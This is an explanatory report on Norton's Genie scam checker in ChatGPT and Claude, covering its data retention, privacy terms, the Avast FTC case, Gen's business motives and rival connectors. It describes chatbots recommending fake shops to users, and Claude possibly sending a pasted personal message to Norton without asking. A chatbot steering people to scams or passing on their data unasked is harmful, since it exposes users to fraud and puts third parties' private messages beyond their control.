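In other cases, the chatbot itself recommends the scam. Norton has warned that chatbots can send shoppers to fake shops, and *AI chatbots might direct you to ghost store scams* (Stark, 2026) quotes Jakub Kroustek of Gen Threat Labs as saying that "nobody has to trick the chatbot". Stark couldn't reproduce Norton's example with the same question, but repeated attempts produced at least one shop that looked fake. Similar Google searches mostly didn't show the same pages. Podqi's larger test of shopping questions is stronger evidence that the problem exists.

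A shopper could use Norton to check a link that ChatGPT has just recommended. But they would first have to doubt the recommendation, and someone who asks a chatbot where to shop probably trusts its answer.

Norton says malicious content served to Gen users through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude rose by 54% in 90 days. It doesn't give the starting number, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 154 or from 100,000 to 154,000. Some of the rise could come from people using chatbots more, or from Gen getting better at detecting such content. Norton published the figure in its announcement of Safe AI, the product it sells as protection against this threat.

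### Protection that runs without a request

Norton's paid products can warn people who never thought to ask for a check. In November 2025 Norton extended its automatic scam protection to all Norton 360 and Norton mobile plans worldwide. Gen's *Norton Expands AI-Powered Scam Protection Features Globally* (2025) says it covers websites, emails, text messages, videos and phone calls. Help Net Security's *From phishing texts to risky Wi-Fi, Norton 360 Deluxe watches the gaps* adds that Secure Calendar looks for suspicious links in calendar invitations.

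Safe SMS can flag the package text when it arrives, and Safe Web can warn about the website if the person taps the link anyway. These features are less suited to a long investment scam on WhatsApp, because Gen's list of channels doesn't mention messaging apps.

Safe AI has three parts, each with its own limits:

| Feature | What it does | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Links | Warns about harmful links in chatbot answers | ChatGPT and Claude in a browser, on Windows and Mac |
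| Action Shield | Blocks unwanted actions by AI tools | Claude, Cursor, OpenClaw and VS Code, on Windows and Mac |
| Safe Zone | Controls which files AI tools can open | Windows only |

Safe Links addresses the fake-shop problem directly, but not for someone using ChatGPT on a phone. None of the three features is clearly designed to stop the fake Claude download pages, which visitors reached through Google ads and where they ran the command themselves. The antivirus software in Norton 360 might still catch the malware.

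An automatic scanner also checks far more genuine messages than a tool people use only when they are suspicious, so it needs a much lower false alarm rate. The imaginary checker from the previous section catches 88.9% of scams and wrongly flags 2.4% of genuine messages. If it scanned 1,000 messages and only 10 were scams, it would catch about 9 of them and raise about 24 false alarms. Nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong, and the user might start ignoring them.

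People can also mistake the absence of a warning for a sign of safety. Wang and colleagues describe a grandfather who dismissed a police warning about a scam because his bank alerted him to small withdrawals. He apparently assumed the bank would have noticed anything serious.

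## Who receives the message, and why is the check free?

Norton's automatic features scan messages as they arrive. The chatbot versions receive much less, because the user chooses what to paste. But each check involves two companies. OpenAI or Anthropic gets the message first, as part of the chat, and the chatbot then sends some or all of it to Norton.

Norton tells Claude users that it receives only what they share "when you invoke it", and that it can't see the rest of their chat history. "Invoke" is a little vague, because Claude can make the request without the user naming Norton. For example, someone might paste in a message from a cousin who needs money and ask for help writing a kind refusal. If the connector is set to "Always allow", Claude could flag the message as a possible scam and send it to Norton without asking.

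The stricter setting lets the user refuse. Pogorelec used it when she tried a rival connector from the security company Malwarebytes. Claude asked before checking a sender's phone number, and she allowed it once.

The chatbot company and Norton each hold a copy of the message. OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms apply to the copy in the chat, and the user's plan and privacy settings can affect what the company does with it. Anthropic says it doesn't run the servers behind other companies' connectors or control how they handle data, so deleting a chat in Claude probably doesn't delete Norton's copy.

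### How long Norton keeps a submission

In Norton's *Products Privacy Notice*, the entry for Genie gives these periods:

| What Norton keeps | How long |
|---|---|
| The original text, email or screenshot, with any personal information in it | 30 days |
| Follow-up questions | 30 days |
| The text after Norton has removed personal data | 1 year |
| Extracts from a submission it couldn't classify, including sender details | 1 year after it saw them |
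| Extracts from a suspected scam or a false alarm, including sender details | Up to 5 years after it last saw them |
| A phone number that is also publicly available and classified | No limit |

The data Norton keeps longest is mostly about the sender. This makes sense for a scam detector, since a scammer may use the same phone number or cryptocurrency address on thousands of people. Each new sighting restarts the five years. But the records can also include genuine senders. If Genie wrongly flags a text from a courier's driver, Norton could keep the driver's number for years, perhaps to avoid repeating the mistake.

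The Genie entry doesn't mention ChatGPT or Claude, and parts of it describe the separate app. The FAQ for Claude users gives no periods and refers them to Norton's privacy policy. The same periods probably apply to the chatbot versions, but Norton should say so.

Norton uses submissions to improve its scam detection as well as to answer the user. It also uses the user's IP address, which reveals their approximate location, to find out where scams are happening, but doesn't store it. With the connector, Norton may see only the IP address of Anthropic's computers.

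Claude users don't need a Norton account, so Norton doesn't automatically learn who they are. This is good for privacy, but it could make deletion harder. People can ask Gen to delete their data, but if they have no account, Gen may not be able to tell which submissions are theirs.

#### Advertising

Gen Digital's *General Privacy Notice* (2026) covers all the company's brands and is much broader than the Genie entry. Gen says it doesn't sell personal data, but it shares some for targeted advertising, which California law treats separately from selling.

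Gen's table for California residents puts the "files, messages and URLs" it analyses for threats in the same category as several other types of customer records. Gen may share records in this category with business partners and affiliates to personalise offers and target advertising, "where we have applicable permissions".

This doesn't necessarily mean that Gen sends pasted texts to advertisers. The group also includes information about devices and how people use Gen's services, which is much more useful for advertising. Gen Digital's list of what it disclosed to advertising partners over the previous 12 months includes online identifiers and people's activity on its websites, services and advertisements. The Genie entry also doesn't list advertising as a purpose. Still, Gen's general notice leaves open the possibility that scam checks are used for advertising, which Gen could rule out in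 one sentence.

### Other people's messages

A long conversation can contain much more personal information than Norton's sample text message about a package, which has hardly any. A daughter who thinks her father is in a romance scam might paste in three months of his messages, including his address, his health problems and the name of his bank. He may not know that she has sent them to two companies, and he might object if he did.

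Group chats and screenshots expose information about more people. A screenshot may show a friend's name in a notification at the top of the screen, and Norton says it keeps images with "all information contained in them" for 30 days.

Cutting the conversation down protects people's privacy, but it can make the check less reliable, especially for a scam that develops slowly. The user can usually remove the victim's name, address and account numbers without affecting the check, but not the sender's number or link. In a screenshot, the user has to crop or cover the victim's details before uploading it, because asking Claude to ignore them doesn't stop Anthropic from receiving them.

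### What Anthropic's labels mean

Anthropic reviews connectors, but not always thoroughly. When a developer submits one, Anthropic automatically scans it for compliance with its policies and lists it as "Community" by default. Before a user connects a Community connector, Claude displays a reminder that Anthropic hasn't reviewed it in depth.

Anthropic may then select connectors that seem especially useful for a closer review, in which reviewers test each tool. Those that pass get the "Verified" label and a checkmark. Developers can't apply for the label, so a good connector may be listed as Community just because Anthropic hasn't selected it.

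The Verified label now seems to mean less than it did. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Connector verification* described Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security". Anthropic now says it reviews them for quality and compatibility, and that the review isn't a security audit. The label also doesn't show that a scam checker's verdicts are accurate, because a reviewer can confirm that Norton's tool returns a result without knowing how many scams it misses.

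It isn't clear which label Norton's connector has. Norton doesn't mention one in its launch article or FAQ, and PromptArmor's copy of the directory entry doesn't show one. A Claude user can look for the checkmark or the word "Community" next to Norton's name before connecting.

Neither label limits what the developer does later. On *Malwarebytes*, the directory page for that company's connector, Anthropic warns that it doesn't control which tools developers offer and can't verify that the tools will work as intended or stay the same. It advises people to use connectors only from developers they trust.

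Gen tells ChatGPT users to search the app directory for "the official Norton app". This is sensible advice, since an app imitating a security brand could collect the messages people submit for checking. But users of the official app still have to rely on Norton's own account of what it does with their data.

### What Avast did with its users' browsing data

Trusting Norton also means trusting Gen, whose other antivirus brands include Avast. In February 2024 the FTC accused Avast of using its antivirus software and browser extensions to collect people's browsing histories, and of selling that data without proper notice or consent. Avast had advertised the same products as protection against online tracking.

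According to the complaint, the sales ran from 2014 to 2020 through a subsidiary called Jumpshot, which had more than 100 customers. The data could include every website a person visited, the exact time of each visit, and the person's city. It could reveal their religion, health concerns or political views.

The FTC found that some of the data carried a unique identifier for each browser, so a buyer could follow one person from site to site, although Avast said it removed identifying information first. In one contract, Jumpshot agreed to give the advertising group Omnicom all the clicks of half its customers in six countries, which Omnicom could combine with data brokers' information about the same people.

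Avast agreed to settle. The final FTC order, which Li (2026) dates to 26 June 2024, required the company to:

- pay $16.5 million, mainly to compensate customers
- stop selling or licensing browsing data from Avast products for advertising
- get people's express consent before selling such data from other products
- delete the data it had given Jumpshot, along with any products or algorithms derived from it
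- tell the affected customers, and set up a privacy programme.

A Gen spokesperson told CBS News that the company disagreed with the FTC's allegations and account of the facts but was pleased to resolve the matter. Avast said it "strongly" disagreed and pointed out that it had closed Jumpshot voluntarily in January 2020. Avast was not yet part of Gen then.

#### What has happened since

The FTC set out to email 3,690,813 people who had bought Avast's antivirus software between August 2014 and January 2020. It paid nearly $15.3 million to 103,152 of them, an average of about $148 each. Fewer than 3% of them received a payment, presumably because most never filed a claim. PPC Land's *FTC sends $15.3 million in refunds to Avast antivirus customers* dates the first payments to 2 December 2025.

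Avast has also faced cases in Europe. In March 2022, the Czech data protection authority found that it had broken the EU's privacy law, and fined it 351 million koruna (about $16 million). Gen Digital (2026) says in its report for the quarter to 3 July that a court upheld the finding in October 2025 but overturned the amount of the fine. Both sides have appealed, and Avast has been refunded for now.

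A Dutch foundation is still seeking compensation for Avast customers in the Netherlands. Gen settled a similar threatened claim in the UK before anyone filed a lawsuit.

In June 2026 Gen's deputy general counsel, Jun Li, certified to the FTC that Avast has the required privacy programme. Li also stated that the Avast companies knew of no serious breach of the order that they hadn't corrected or disclosed. Making a false statement to a regulator would be risky, but this is still the company's own assessment.

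#### What the case means for Norton's users

The FTC brought the Avast case against Avast and Jumpshot over the sale of browsing data, which ended almost seven years ago, so the case isn't evidence that Norton sells the messages people paste. For the same reasons, the FTC's order probably doesn't cover scam checks in ChatGPT or Claude.

Norton promises to remove personal data from submissions and keeps the remaining text for a year, but this may not be enough to keep people anonymous. A message without names or phone numbers can still describe someone's divorce, job and illness in enough detail for an acquaintance to recognise them. Norton hasn't published how it removes personal data or how often it misses some.

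### What Norton gets from a free check

Norton openly uses the connector to promote its products. In the FAQ, Norton offers Claude users "personalized recommendations", and PromptArmor lists "recommendations" among the connector's keywords.

Norton can also gain threat data from submissions, which help it improve Genie. If someone pastes a text into Claude an hour after receiving it, Norton could see a new scam link before other security companies do. Gen says it may share this data with other companies, so other people may benefit too. It hasn't said how much useful data the chatbot versions have provided.

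Gen probably has other motives too, though this is an inference. The most obvious is to reach people who have never bought Norton software. So many people already ask ChatGPT about scams that Norton would gain a large audience by handling even a small share of their questions.

Norton also has a defensive motive. It sells scam protection, so it could lose customers if people follow Colburn's advice to skip dedicated scam apps and just ask a chatbot. An add-on inside the chatbot keeps Norton's name in front of people who might otherwise forget it. Norton's claim that a chatbot alone "doesn't cut it" is also an argument for buying security software.

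A free check could pay for itself even if very few users bought anything. Gizmodo reported that Norton's cheapest antivirus plan starts at $2.50 a month, or $30 a year. If, hypothetically, one free user in 200 bought a year's plan, Norton would take in an average of 15 cents per free user. That might well cover a few automated checks, though Norton hasn't published what a check costs.

Gen's finances suggest that selling more products to existing customers ("cross-sell") matters a lot to the company. Quartr's *Gen Digital (GEN) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026) reports 81 million paying customers in August and record cross-sell. Gen Digital reports that quarterly revenue from the part of the business that includes identity protection and financial services rose 26% in a year, to $490 million.

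Gen's revenue from security and privacy software fell from $869 million to $846 million, but the earlier quarter was a week longer, and revenue per week rose by about 5%. The business therefore isn't shrinking, but Gen could still gain from the connector, because someone who has just typed their details into a fake bank page is an obvious customer for identity protection.

In February, a month before the ChatGPT launch, Gen's chief executive, Vincent Pilette, talked about combining information on customers' security, identity and finances to provide "contextual recommendations" (Gen Digital, *Gen Reports Strong Q3 FY26 Results and Raises FY26 Guidance*, 2026). He was describing the strategy for Gen's whole business, and nothing he said shows that Gen uses pasted messages this way.

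Gen doesn't appear to have published how many people use Genie through ChatGPT or Claude, or how many of them later become customers. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the connector is an important sales channel or a cheap experiment.

A company that sells protection could also benefit from making people more worried. There's no sign that Genie exaggerates threats to sell software. In Pogorelec's test, it cleared a Black Friday offer for a password manager, a type of product Norton also sells, but one email is too little evidence to rule out exaggeration.

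### How Malwarebytes and McAfee compare

Norton has at least two direct rivals inside ChatGPT, and one of them is also in Claude:

| | Norton | Malwarebytes | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | ChatGPT, Claude | ChatGPT, Claude | ChatGPT |
| What people can check | Messages, emails, links, phone numbers, images | Messages, emails, links, phone numbers, screenshots | Messages, emails, links, screenshots, social media posts |
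| Ratings | Safe; Malicious or Suspicious; Unknown | Safe; Suspicious; Malicious; Unknown | An explanation of the warning signs |
| Account | No Norton account needed in Claude | No Malwarebytes account needed in Claude | No McAfee subscription needed |

The McAfee column comes from a short test by Pogorelec, who doesn't mention a fixed set of ratings. Malwarebytes uses "suspicious" for something that may be dangerous and "malicious" for a confirmed threat, which is clearer than Norton's combined rating.

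The companies differ most in what they receive. Malwarebytes says that when someone uses it in Claude, it gets only the items to check, such as links, phone numbers and email addresses, and doesn't store the conversation. The names of its six tools fit this description, since none suggests a check of a whole message. Claude reads the message and picks out the details to check.

That is better for the father whose daughter is worried about him, because his messages would go to Anthropic but not to a security company. It also means Malwarebytes can't judge the wording, so if a scammer asks for money without including a suspicious link or number, the verdict depends entirely on Claude.

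Pogorelec tested Claude with a speeding-fine text like the one in her Norton test. Malwarebytes rated the sender's number "Unknown", but Claude still called the message a likely scam because the number had a Philippine country code and the text pressed her to act.

When Pogorelec tried McAfee on a similar text, ChatGPT pointed out the non-government web address, the strict deadlines and the threat to suspend the vehicle's registration. The Norton, Malwarebytes and McAfee tests all ended in a warning, but Claude gave the warning in the Malwarebytes test. She doesn't say whether she used exactly the same text each time, so the results don't show which product is best.

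Malwarebytes was less helpful with two delivery updates from IKEA. It rated both shortened links "Unknown", but found that one led towards an IKEA order page and the other was offline. Pogorelec could then check the order in the IKEA app without opening the link.

Malwarebytes also gives users more choice about sharing threat data than Norton does. Its connector has a separate tool for reporting a scam, and Malwarebytes says a report contains only the link, phone number or email address. Norton uses submissions to Genie to improve its detection, with no separate reporting step.

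#### Who was first?

Malwarebytes (2026) called its ChatGPT app "first of its kind" when it launched on 2 February, 30 days before Gen announced Norton's. Malwarebytes also preceded Norton in Claude, since TechIntelPro's *Malwarebytes Launches Free Scam Detection Connector for Claude* (2026) is dated 30 April, two months before Norton's announcement. These dates show that Norton was not first on either platform, though another company may have preceded Malwarebytes.

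In the headline of its March announcement, Gen calls Genie "the world's first AI-powered scam detector" and says it is now in ChatGPT. "First" refers to the original 2023 app, so it doesn't conflict with Malwarebytes's claim. It's still hard to accept as written, because email filters were using machine learning to catch phishing long before 2023. Genie may have been the first consumer app that let people paste in a message and discuss the verdict with an AI, but that is a much narrower claim.
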